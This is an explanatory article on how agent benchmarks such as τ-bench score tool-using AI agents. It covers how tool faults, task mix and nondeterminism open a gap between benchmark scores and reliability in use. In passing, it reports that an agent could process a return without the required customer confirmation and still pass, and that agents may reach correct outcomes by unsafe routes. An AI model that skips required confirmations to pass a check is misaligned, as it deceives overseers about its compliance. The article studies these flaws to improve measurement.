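# The gap between AI agents' benchmark scores and their reliability when tools and services fail

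## What an agent benchmark measures and what a fault is

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a flight search or a customer database, and reading their results. Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, to compare agents, and the main result is usually the share of tasks an agent completes. Most benchmarks use tools that work, but in ordinary use services time out, data formats change and caches return old records, so an agent may complete a smaller share of its tasks than its score suggests. The gap is the agent's score with working tools minus its reliability in use.

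### How an agent works and how a test scores it

Suppose a passenger with a morning booking asks an airline's AI agent for a flight on the same day that lands before 6 p.m. The language model receives this request with a list of the tools it may call and, usually, a document of company rules. It writes a call to the search tool, giving the route and date. The software around the model, known as the scaffold, runs the search and adds the result, a list of flights with times and free seats, to the text the model reads next. The model picks a flight and calls a tool that holds a seat and returns a reference number. It uses that number to call another tool, which moves the booking and releases the old seat. A last call emails the passenger the new itinerary. Every call after the search depends on something an earlier call returned, so an early mistake can affect many later steps.

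The scaffold also handles retries and controls how error messages reach the model. A score therefore measures the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) states. The scaffold's effect on the score can be large. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a software layer that attached guidance to tool errors raised pass rates on tasks with such errors by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones.

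When a run ends, the conversation and the database may not match. An agent can write that a flight is booked when no reservation exists, so many benchmarks check the database. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this type for customer service. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has to help while following the company's rules. The airline part has 50 tasks, a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and 13 tools, six of which can change the data.

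Each task comes with a hidden record of the correct changes to the database. The test designers wrote the simulated customer's instructions so that the rules allow only one correct outcome. The score for a run is

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where both factors are either 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the final database is identical to the target. The second is 1 only if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. In one of the retail tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, and the shop's rules permit only one of these. She prefers whichever saves more money and wants to hear both amounts. The agent passes if the return of the bottle is the only change it makes and if the figures 54.04 and 41.64 both appear in its messages. It may look up whatever it likes on the way.

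The task success rate is the share of runs that pass this check. When it is measured with all tools and services behaving as documented, it is called the nominal score. Even without tool failures, this score contains some measurement error, because the check can misjudge a run. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could process a return without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the rules, and still score 1. Anthropic describes the opposite error in a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the designers had intended, but the check marked the run as failed.

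### What the test holds fixed

The tools in τ-bench are deterministic Python functions, so the same call on the same database always gives the same result. A correct call always works. The tools do return errors, but only as the proper response to a bad call. For example, if the agent supplies a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error that the payment was not found.

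Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) state this assumption formally in *Beyond Function Calling*. Let $s_t$ be the state of the environment at step $t$ and $a_t$ the agent's action. The function $P_0(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state in a clean environment, where a valid call reliably returns the documented output. Unreliable tools replace $P_0$ with a different function, $P_h$. Under $P_0$, the difficulty is choosing the right tool and arguments. Under $P_h$, the agent must also decide whether to trust the output, and it cannot directly see whether a field is out of date or whether an error is temporary. The best behaviour can therefore differ. An agent that never double-checks a search result saves calls under $P_0$ and loses nothing, so a clean benchmark gives no reason to prefer a more careful agent.

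Most agent benchmarks test agents in environments where the tools work properly. Tian and colleagues compared their own benchmark with ten others, checking each for five kinds of tool problems, including failed execution, outdated documentation and contradictory sources. Nine of the ten had none of these problems, and the tenth, AgentNoiseBench, had two.

Consistent tool behavior makes it fairer to compare models. If a service timed out for one model and not for another, the difference in their scores would partly reflect luck. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of how efficiently agents use tools, uses the same tools and environment for all models so that any difference comes from the models. *T1-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of booking and other service tasks, uses deterministic data to make its results reproducible. However, a high score may depend a good deal on these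 test conditions. *AgentCheck* (2026), which describes a tool for testing agents under faults, states that agents succeed on such benchmarks "precisely because the tools behave".

Besides tool behaviour, benchmarks hold constant other things that vary in real use. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, list several: the order of the fields in a record, the format of dates, the names of parameters, and the wording of the request ("cancel my subscription" or "end my plan"). Some of these changes, such as reordering a record's fields, are harmless in themselves because the record is still correct, but a date format that changes while the documentation stays the same is a defect. τ-bench is less rigid about wording than most benchmarks, because its simulated customer phrases the same underlying instructions differently from run to run. Benchmarks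 also often run each task only once, and *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) notes the objection that a single run cannot capture consistency. Yao and colleagues ran each task at least three times for their main results.

### From fault to failure

The vocabulary for what happens when tools misbehave is older than language models. It comes from dependability engineering, the study of how far people can justifiably rely on a computer system. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, separate three things that everyday speech runs together:

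- A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service.
- An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.
- A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

A fault causes an error, and the error may cause a failure. This chain repeats wherever one system depends on another. Suppose the airline's search service caches flight times and the cache stops refreshing. That is a fault inside the search service, and the outdated time in the cache is an error. Once the service returns that time to the agent, the service has failed. For the agent, this failure is an external fault. It puts a wrong arrival time into the text the model works from, which is an error in the agent's state. If the agent books the wrong flight as a result, it has failed the passenger.

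The chain can stop before it reaches a failure. Avižienis and colleagues name two factors that decide whether an error leads to a failure. The first is the system's structure, especially any redundancy, whether designed or accidental. A scaffold that repeats a timed-out call before the model sees the timeout is designed redundancy. The redundancy is accidental if the hold tool happens to return the arrival time too, and the model notices that it differs from the one in the search result. The second factor is the system's behavior. The outdated record may concern a flight the agent would never have chosen, or a later search may overwrite it. In each of these cases, a tool failed but the task succeeded. *On Dependability Concepts* (2004), a set of conference slides, notes more generally that a component's failure need not be a fault for the system around it. The number of tool failures is therefore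 a poor measure of the number of failed tasks.

Avižienis and colleagues add that an external fault can harm a system only if the system has a weakness that lets the fault in. In an agent, the weakness might be a missing rule for retries or a tendency to act on search results without checking them. The same outage can make one agent's run fail without affecting another's, so a test with broken tools gives information about the agent as well as the tools.

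The word "adjudged" in the definition matters because people can disagree about where the fault lies. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed. If the retrieval tool is documented as returning documents that match a query, but not necessarily current ones, it worked correctly. Avižienis and colleagues would place the fault in the specification, which did not describe what the users needed. A test that checks only whether a tool behaves as documented can miss this kind of fault.

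Deliberate attacks, in which someone chooses the fault and its timing to do harm, are a different problem from the incidental faults discussed here.

### Explicit and silent, transient and permanent

An explicit fault comes with a signal such as an error code or a timeout, while a silent fault produces a well-formed result with the wrong content. Some papers call silent faults implicit, including *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool faults. In older work by Avižienis and colleagues, a "silent failure" instead means that a system delivers nothing at all, and a failure without a warning is called "unsignaled".

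Either kind of fault can occur in the rebooking task. In an explicit fault, the hold tool might return error 503, the standard code for a temporarily unavailable service. The agent sees the error and has no reference number to carry forward. If it calls again and the tool works, the final database matches the target and the run passes. In a silent fault, the search might return yesterday's record of a flight, which shows a 17:20 arrival, although the airline has since moved it to 19:05. The hold and the confirmation both go through because the flight exists and has free seats, and the email gives the old arrival time. All four calls appear to succeed and the conversation looks complete, but the passenger is on a flight that lands too late, and the comparison with the target database fails.

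The two kinds differ in how the problem reaches the agent, and one cause can produce either. Suppose a flight search tool's date parameter is renamed. The tool may reject a call that uses the old name, which is how *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) simulates such a change. Or software between the agent and the tool may drop the argument and fill in a default, one of the invocation errors that Tian and colleagues describe. The agent then receives a normal-looking list of flights for the wrong day.

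Silent faults also differ in how much evidence they leave. AgentCheck asked five agents for India's current population and gave them a 2011 census figure, with the year included in the data. Two of the agents read the year and returned the latest figure, while three gave the old one as current. Zhu and colleagues mention a negative stock count, which is obviously impossible. Kraishan's silent faults include a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent and a list with one element missing, and the tool's answer may contain no sign of either. If the only suitable flight is missing from the search results, the agent can't find it by reading the list more carefully; it would need a second source. A low score on silent faults can therefore reflect both carelessness and faults that the agent couldn't have detected from the tool's answer.

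Even so, an error signal makes agents more likely to notice a fault. Across six models, Kraishan found that agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit fault and 58.8% of trials with a silent one. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no fault, so some of the apparent detections of silent faults were probably not responses to the fault.

The other distinction is between transient faults, which a retry can clear, and permanent faults, which persist however often the agent repeats the call. In ToolMaze, the transient explicit faults include error 503, gateway timeouts and the "too many requests" message from an overloaded service. The permanent ones include tools that no longer exist and accounts without access. The table applies both distinctions to the rebooking task.

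| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | The hold tool returns error 503 once and works on the next call. | The airline has withdrawn the hold tool, and every call returns an error. |
| **Silent** | One search returns an outdated arrival time; a repeated search returns the right one. | The search service keeps returning the wrong arrival time until somebody corrects the record. |

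Retrying is the remedy for faults in the left-hand column. For those in the right-hand column it wastes calls, and the agent has to find another way to do the task or stop and report the problem. A retry would help with a silent transient fault, but the agent has no error message to prompt one.

Hardware engineers distinguish transient from permanent faults by duration. Dubrova's lecture slides *Design of Fault Tolerant Systems* define a permanent fault as one that remains indefinitely unless somebody takes corrective action. The two definitions usually agree, but they differ when an outage outlasts the run. If a search service is down for an hour, the fault is transient by the engineers' definition. But if the agent must answer the passenger within ten minutes, the fault is permanent for that run because no number of retries will clear it in time.

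A retry can also do damage. If the confirmation call times out, the airline's system may have rejected the change, or it may have made the change but its reply never arrived. The agent sees the same timeout either way. Repeating the call is right if the change was rejected but may book a second seat if it was made, so a careful agent would look up the reservation before trying again.

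## Ways to define the gap

Calculating the gap requires defining reliability and comparing it with the nominal score, and researchers disagree about how to do both. Some doubt that the engineering definition of reliability applies to agents. Those who measure the effect of faults use different methods, and the choice of method can change which of two agents looks more fragile. Some subtract one score from another, others divide one by the other, and one maps success rates over a grid of conditions.

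### The classical definition

The American National Standards Institute defines software reliability as the probability that a program runs without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. A period of time suits software that runs continuously, such as a controller in a power plant. An agent that rebooks passengers handles one request after another, so a number of tasks is a better unit than a number of hours. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, adapt the definition accordingly:

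$$R(n, \pi) = \Pr(\text{the next } n \text{ tasks all succeed}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the operational profile, which lists the tasks and conditions a system meets in use and how often each occurs. The $n$ tasks are independent random draws from that profile.

For $n = 1$, the formula gives the probability that the agent does a single task correctly under the mix of tasks and faults it meets in use. This probability is the operational reliability that the gap compares with the nominal score. Larger values of $n$ set a stricter standard. An agent that gets 95% of tasks right has only a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right.

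### Whether the definition fits agents

Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not transfer directly to agents because it assumes a clear notion of failure, an operational profile and a bounded set of operating conditions, all of which they consider ill-defined for agents. Zhao (2026) takes the opposite view of language models in general, arguing in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that their difficulties "call for more careful modelling, not a different meaning of reliability".

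Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent may reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, or produce an outcome that looks acceptable but breaks an unstated constraint. These cases are a reason to state a rule for what counts as failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues make reliability conditional on a stated definition of failure and a stated scoring procedure, so two organizations with different rules can correctly report different reliabilities for the same agent. Rabanser and colleagues' own measure of fault tolerance also needs such a rule, because it counts successful runs.

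The objection about the operational profile is stronger. An agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers did not list, so there is no fixed distribution of tasks to average over. This seems right for a general assistant with access to the whole web, but an airline's rebooking agent has a much narrower job, and the airline has records of what passengers ask for. Zhao draws a comparison with self-driving cars, whose developers restrict a reliability claim to an operational design domain (the roads, weather and traffic the car is built for) and then need to know how often each situation occurs within it.

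A profile also doesn't have to be exact. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) assessed a system that looks up the hazard statements the European Chemicals Agency lists for a substance. The paper assumed that 20% of requests concern substances with one hazard statement and 80% concern substances with several. When the first share was allowed to vary from 5% to 35%, the range of failure probabilities for three models voting together widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, which is still usable. The profile's weak point is that it was declared instead of estimated from a usage log. Its categories also depend on the correct answer, so an operator would need some other feature, such as the size of the molecule, to sort incoming requests.

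Rabanser and colleagues note that agents behave randomly and that their operating conditions, including the software, data and users around them, keep changing. Reliability is a probability, so it already allows for randomness, but changing conditions are a real problem. Zhao proposes tying each claim to a fixed version of the service and listing the changes that would require a new assessment. This is harder for agents than for a model that only answers questions, because tools, memory and outside services can change while the model stays the same. Zhao concedes that a full reliability framework for agents still has to be built.

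Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agents from their method because memory and tool use can make the outcome of one task depend on earlier ones. If a search service is down for an hour, for example, failures cluster in that hour. The formula for $n$ tasks in a row then gives the wrong answer, because it assumes independent draws. Clustering also makes the average share of tasks that fail harder to estimate from a small sample, but it doesn't change what that average means.

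Researchers can also easily apply the classical formula to tests that leave out the faults. Tunctürk and colleagues ran their agents on saved copies of the agency's pages, so the pages always loaded. They also dropped three of their 270 calls because the service that runs the model Gemini 2.5 Flash returned error 503 on three attempts in a row, though a user would have received no answer. Weighting their published counts by the assumed profile gives the Gemini agent a failure rate of 8.1%, or 11.1% if the three dropped calls count as failures. The lower figure is closer to a nominal score than to a measure of reliability in use.

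Rabanser and colleagues also want researchers to formalise failures, usage and operating conditions eventually, but they would measure first. They describe their disagreement with a purely formal approach as one about sequence. An airline that knows its requests and its services can already use the classical definition as a target, but the developer of a general-purpose agent cannot publish a single operational reliability figure for it, because every customer has a different profile.

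### Differences and ratios

Tian and colleagues define the effect of unreliable tools as an agent's performance in a clean environment minus its performance in a faulty one. In their benchmark, ToolBench-X, adding a fault doesn't change a task's correct answer, and at least one way of reaching it remains, so the difference doesn't come from harder questions or impossible tasks. On a sample of 200 tasks, five models lost roughly 35 to 50 percentage points.

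Those losses apply when every task contains a fault. In actual use, the effect depends on exposure, the share of runs in which at least one fault reaches the agent. If this happened in one run in ten, a 40-point loss would lower the overall success rate by 4 points.

Rabanser and colleagues use a ratio instead:

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right),$$

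where $\text{Acc}_0$ is the nominal score and $\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}$ is the share of tasks the agent completes with injected faults. They want to separate reliability from capability, and a difference does this badly. An agent that completes half its tasks can lose at most 50 points, so a weak agent may look sturdy only because it has little to lose. The ratio adjusts for the starting point.

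The two definitions can disagree. Suppose agent A falls from 90% to 72% when faults occur, and agent B falls from 50% to 40%.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with working tools | 90% | 50% |
| Score with faults | 72% | 40% |
| Ratio of the two scores | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Difference | 18 points | 10 points |
| Growth in failures | 2.8 times (10% to 28%) | 1.2 times (50% to 60%) |

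The agents are equally robust when measured by the ratio, but the difference shows that faults reduce A's score by nearly twice as much as B's. The contrast is larger still in the growth in failures, which matters to a company whose staff deal with each failed task. They would have almost three times as much work with A, but only a fifth more with B. If B fell to 38% instead of 40%, its ratio would drop to 0.76, making it the more fragile agent by that measure, while A would still be more fragile by the difference.

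A completes 72% of tasks under faults and B completes 40%, so A is the better choice on these numbers even though its score drops more. None of these comparisons is enough to choose an agent, but a developer deciding where to spend effort might still care about the ratio. If a fault ruins one in five otherwise successful runs regardless of the task, the ratio will be 0.8 for strong and weak agents alike, and it may carry over to new tasks better than a difference would.

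However, the ratio needs to be read alongside the nominal score. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) gives the extreme case of an untrained model that answers at random. Corrupted inputs don't make it worse, so its ratio is a perfect 1. An agent that ignored its tools and guessed would get the same result. The 2020 study therefore compares ratios only between networks with similar clean accuracy. *CHAOS* (2025), a benchmark for models that read charts, instead combines relative and absolute losses in one score.

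Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, propose an established statistic, Cohen's $h$, which compares two proportions:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_{\text{changed}}} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_{\text{original}}}.$$

They tested models on typos, paraphrases and distracting passages, but the formula also works for tool faults. It gives −0.47 for A and −0.20 for B, so A is more affected by this measure, as it is by the difference in scores. The formula gives a rise from 10% to 80% the same size as a fall from 80% to 10%, whereas relative change gives a 700% gain and an 87.5% loss. It also works when the original score is zero, where a ratio is undefined.

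The choice of definition may matter less for broad trends across many models. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), which studied changes that preserve the meaning of a question, reports similar trends for every robustness metric it examined. The disagreement over A and B remains, however, because their nominal scores are far apart.

### What the cap removes

Rabanser and colleagues cap their ratio at 1, so an agent that does better with faults gets the same score as one whose results don't change. Suppose an agent completes 20 of 26 tasks in the clean test and 22 in the faulty one. Its ratio is 1.1, which the cap lowers to 1. This hides the improvement, which may be luck or may have occurred because an error message led the agent to check its work more carefully.

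The cap also distorts averages. Suppose a second agent does the reverse, completing 22 tasks without faults and 20 with them, for a ratio of 0.91. Together the two agents completed as many tasks with faults as without, but their average capped score is about 0.95. Random variation alone can therefore make faults look slightly harmful. This matters most for scores close to 1, where Rabanser and colleagues found that most models' fault scores on τ-bench cluster.

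Even an uncapped ratio can hide changes that cancel out. If faults make an agent fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, neither the ratio nor the difference shows an effect. Ackerman and colleagues found a mild version of this when they reworded a set of factual questions. Llama3-Instruct's accuracy fell only from 37% to 33%. On their scale from −1 to 1, the average change was −0.04, but the average size of the change, ignoring its direction, was 0.15. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) instead counts the tasks whose result changes in either direction. For an agent, such a count would show whether faults changed which tasks it passed, even if its average score stayed the same.

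### A surface of success rates

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) replaces the single comparison with a function of three variables, $R(k, \varepsilon, \lambda)$. The agent attempts each task $k$ times and passes only if all $k$ runs succeed. The probability of passing is called pass^k. It differs from $R(n, \pi)$, which concerns $n$ tasks drawn from the profile instead of $k$ runs of the same task. The variable $\varepsilon$ measures how heavily the test rewords the request, and $\lambda$ measures how often tool calls fail. At $\lambda = 0.2$, about 15 to 20% of calls fail.

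The surface can show combinations that a single score would miss, such as an agent that copes with rewording and with faults but not with both at once. But it gives success rates, so measuring a gap means choosing two points to compare, and the size of the gap depends on the choice. For example, if A and B from the table each have a constant chance of success across all tasks and their runs are independent, moving from $k = 1$ to $k = 2$ raises A's loss from 18 points to 29 and lowers B's from 10 to 9.

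Gupta measured only a small part of the surface, with $k = 2$, three levels of rewording and two levels of faults. The reported success rate falls from 96.88% at the baseline to 84.0% with the most rewording and faults, a drop of about 13 points that combines the effects of both. The baseline may also include runs with faults, because 96.88% equals 155 of 160 runs, and 160 is the number of runs per model without rewording across both fault levels combined.

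Gupta proposes summarizing the surface in one number, its volume, which is an integral over all three variables. The integral covers values of $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, far beyond the measured points, and gives every combination equal weight. A service that fails on every call counts as much as one that never fails. An average that describes actual use has to weight each condition by how often it occurs.

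### Splitting the gap in two

With such weights, the gap separates into a part that comes from the choice of tasks and a part that comes from faults. Let $d$ be a type of task and $f$ the condition of the tools during a run, where $f = 0$ means that everything works. Three quantities are needed:

- $q(d)$ is the share of the benchmark's tasks that are of type $d$.
- $\pi(d,f)$ is the share of runs in use that combine task type $d$ with condition $f$. Adding these shares over all conditions gives $\pi(d)$, the share of task type $d$ in use.
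- $s(d,f)$ is the agent's success rate on task type $d$ under condition $f$.

The nominal score is $\sum_d q(d)\,s(d,0)$, and operational reliability is $\sum_{d,f} \pi(d,f)\,s(d,f)$. Between them lies the score the agent would get on the tasks it meets in use if the tools always worked, $\sum_d \pi(d)\,s(d,0)$. Subtracting this middle quantity from the nominal score, and operational reliability from the middle quantity, gives

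$$\text{gap} = \underbrace{\sum_d \big(q(d) - \pi(d)\big)\,s(d,0)}_{\text{task-mix term}} + \underbrace{\sum_{d,f} \pi(d,f)\,\big(s(d,0) - s(d,f)\big)}_{\text{fault term}}.$$

The task-mix term is the part of the gap that would remain if no tool failed. It is positive when the benchmark has a larger share of tasks that are easy for the agent than real use does, and negative when it has a larger share of hard ones. The fault term is the drop in success that faults cause on the tasks the agent is given in real use, with each drop weighted by how often that task and that fault occur together.

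Suppose an airline's agent handles two types of request, with these invented figures:

| | Flight lookups | Rebookings |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the benchmark | 50% | 50% |
| Share of requests in use | 30% | 70% |
| Success with working tools | 95% | 75% |
| Share of these requests that meet a fault | 10% | 20% |
| Success when a fault occurs | 85% | 35% |

The nominal score is 85%. The airline has more rebookings than the benchmark, which lowers the score by 4.0 points. Faults lower it by another 5.9 points, nearly all of them on rebookings. Operational reliability is therefore 75.1%, and the gap is 9.9 points.

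Now suppose lookups make up 80% of requests and nothing else changes. The task-mix term becomes −6.0 points and the fault term 2.4, so the gap is −3.6 points. Because the agent does better in use than on the benchmark, someone who saw only the total could conclude that faults were harmless, even though they still cause some runs to fail.

The task-mix term can be large for real models. Zhao cites results in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on an easier set of reading questions and 55.2% on a harder one. It would score 73.1% on a benchmark that weighted the two sets equally, but 62.3% for a user who asked four hard questions for every easy one. That gap of almost 11 points would exist even if no tool or service failed.

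Tian and colleagues' difference is the average loss over the benchmark's tasks, with a fault in every one. To get the fault term, an operator would have to weight each loss by how often that task and fault occur together in its own use, because faults may be more common on the tasks where they do the most harm. In the airline example, 17% of requests meet a fault, and the average loss would be 31 points if every request met one. Multiplying the two gives 5.3 points, but the correct fault term is 5.9.

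How often a fault occurs can matter more than how many kinds of fault an agent can handle. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only about once every 5,000 years on average. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

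The wording of requests affects how to set up the sums. Zhao cites differences of up to 76 percentage points in one model's accuracy when only the format of the prompt changed. If users phrase requests differently from the benchmark, the test's value of $s(d,0)$ may be wrong for them. An analyst can treat different phrasings as different task types, which puts their effect in the task-mix term, but must not also count it as a separate loss.

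The other concerns exposure, which depends partly on the agent, because an agent that makes more calls has more chances to encounter a fault. In Gupta's experiments, one agent design encountered 47 faults and another encountered 52 at the same fault level. To compare agents fairly, $f$ should describe the state of the services, such as "the search tool fails on 10% of calls", rather than the faults a particular agent encountered.

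The split assumes that the benchmark and the operator count success in the same way. If they don't, let $u(d,f)$ be the success rate under the operator's rule and keep $s(d,f)$ for the benchmark's. Operational reliability is then $\sum_{d,f} \pi(d,f)\,u(d,f)$, and the gap gains a scoring term:

$$\sum_{d,f} \pi(d,f)\,\big(s(d,f) - u(d,f)\big).$$

The scoring term is positive if the benchmark passes runs that the operator would reject, such as the unconfirmed return in τ-bench, and negative if the operator is more lenient than the benchmark. Suppose the airline in the first example also accepts rebooking runs in which the agent reports that a tool is down and transfers the passenger to staff. If that raises success on rebookings with faults from 35% to 65%, the scoring term is −4.2 points and the gap shrinks from 9.9 points to 5.7, with no change in the agent's behavior.

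## Variation between runs and the precision of a measured gap

The success rates in these formulas are estimated from test runs, and an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next even when every tool works and the request is the same. Some of the difference between a test with working tools and one with tool faults may therefore be due to chance. The size of that share depends on how consistent the agent is and how the test is designed.

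### Why the same task can pass and then fail

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. In the rebooking task, one draw might lead the agent to check the arrival time before holding a seat, while another might lead it to skip the check, and every later step depends on that choice.

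At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so the same input should give the same output. Yet commercial language model services still vary at this setting, as Thinking Machines Lab explains in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the order changes because a server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change how the hardware groups the sums. The answer to one request may then depend on how many other people are using the service. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can determine which one is picked. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, small differences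 in early tokens can lead to different lines of reasoning and change the accuracy.

Engineers can write the calculations so that the batch doesn't affect the output, but this is slow. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a single request that needed repeatable output cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines another cause of variation. Even when requests are sent one at a time, reusing stored calculations from an earlier request can change the output.

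Other parts of a test can vary too, such as the simulated customer in τ-bench. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested three open models that operate a desktop by clicking and typing. They ran the models at temperature zero, with calculations that did not depend on the batch, but the runs still differed. UI-TARS-1.5 solved 29.0% of tasks on average and 20.5% in all three runs, whereas identical runs would have made these figures equal. The other two models showed similar drops. Compared with ordinary sampling, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for two of the models and fell for the third.

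### Measures for repeated runs

Let $p_i$ be the probability that an agent succeeds on task $i$ in a single run. If the runs are independent, then for that task

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p_i)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p_i^k.$$

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, while pass^k, which ReliabilityBench also uses, is the probability that all $k$ succeed. A benchmark's score on either metric is the average over its tasks. Pass@k suits an operator who can check each result, for example by running tests on code, and try again if it fails. Pass^k suits an operator who needs the agent to handle the same request correctly every time.

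Rabanser and colleagues add a measure of outcome consistency. If $\hat p_i$ is the observed share of successful runs on task $i$, that task scores $(2\hat p_i-1)^2$, and outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time.

Suppose two agents, C and D, both average 80% on ten tasks. C has an 80% chance of solving each task. D always solves eight tasks and never solves the other two.

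| Measure | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 0.9997 | 0.80 |
| pass^5 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |

Raising the average to the fifth power gives $0.8^5 = 0.33$, which is right for C and far too low for D. D's ten tasks contribute eight ones and two zeros, which stay the same when raised to any positive power, so their average remains 0.8. An analyst has to raise each task's success rate to the fifth power before averaging, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. For D, 0.33 is instead the probability that five tasks drawn at random, with repeats allowed, all succeed, which is the classical $R(5, \pi)$ with all ten tasks equally common.

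An airline could identify the two tasks that D can't do and send them to staff. It couldn't predict which requests C would get wrong, although a second attempt would usually succeed.

In practice $p_i$ is unknown. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $N$ runs on a task, the unbiased estimates are

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

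The second formula gives the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. With four successes in five runs, the estimate of pass^3 is 4/10, or 0.40. Cubing the observed 80% would give 0.51, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average.

Measured outcome consistency is also too high when there are few runs. C's true value is 0.36, but a test with five runs per task would give 0.49 on average, because about a third of C's tasks would pass all five runs by luck. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore hard to compare.

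### How consistent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on GAIA's 165 questions, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Those 26 tasks remained after other researchers found errors in 24 of the original 50. The study's protocol was to run each task five times, at temperature zero for models that allow it.

In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, outcome consistency averaged over the two benchmarks ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. These figures are corrected. The preprint's formula wrongly gave a score of zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all, so its consistency figures are too low.

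The least accurate agent completed 16.7% of its tasks but has a consistency of 0.80, because failing a task every time counts as consistent. At that accuracy, consistency can't fall below 0.44, whereas an agent that completes half its tasks can score anything from 0 to 1. Consistency can therefore stay nearly level while accuracy rises steeply. On the airline tasks, Princeton University's page *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 20.5% and a consistency of 0.76, and its page *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 79.5% and 0.83.

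Both pairs of figures are consistent with three runs per task but not five. For example, 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs (three for each of the 26 tasks), but no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that percentage. If each task was run three times, the consistency scores mean that GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks and Claude 3 Haiku on seven.

A larger set of runs shows a similar share of mixed outcomes. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed results from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks involving 32 applications, such as Gmail and Kubernetes. Twenty-two models attempted each task three times. Among the 2,286 model-task pairs with three complete runs, 65.0% failed every time, 12.5% succeeded every time and 22.5% had mixed outcomes.

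These counts imply an average success rate of 23.6%. If every pair had that chance of success on each run, 1.3% of the pairs would succeed in all three runs, about a tenth of the true share. Overall, the results are closer to agent D's than to agent C's, because most of the variation in success comes from which model is attempting which task. But the models were often inconsistent on tasks they could do, since 64% of the 801 pairs with at least one success also had at least one failure. Three runs also miss some of the inconsistency, because a model with a 90% chance of success on a task will succeed in all three runs 73% of the time.

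Lee proposes that runs fail through gradual drift. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs. Through the first half of a run, successful and failed attempts matched this list about equally well, and a clear difference appeared only later. After a call to a tool outside the list, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. Lee interprets this drift as a cause of failure, but misreading a result may cause both the unusual tool choices and the failure. Lee also assumes that only the model's random sampling differed between runs. If any of the 32 applications behaved differently from one run to the next, faults caused some of the mixed outcomes.

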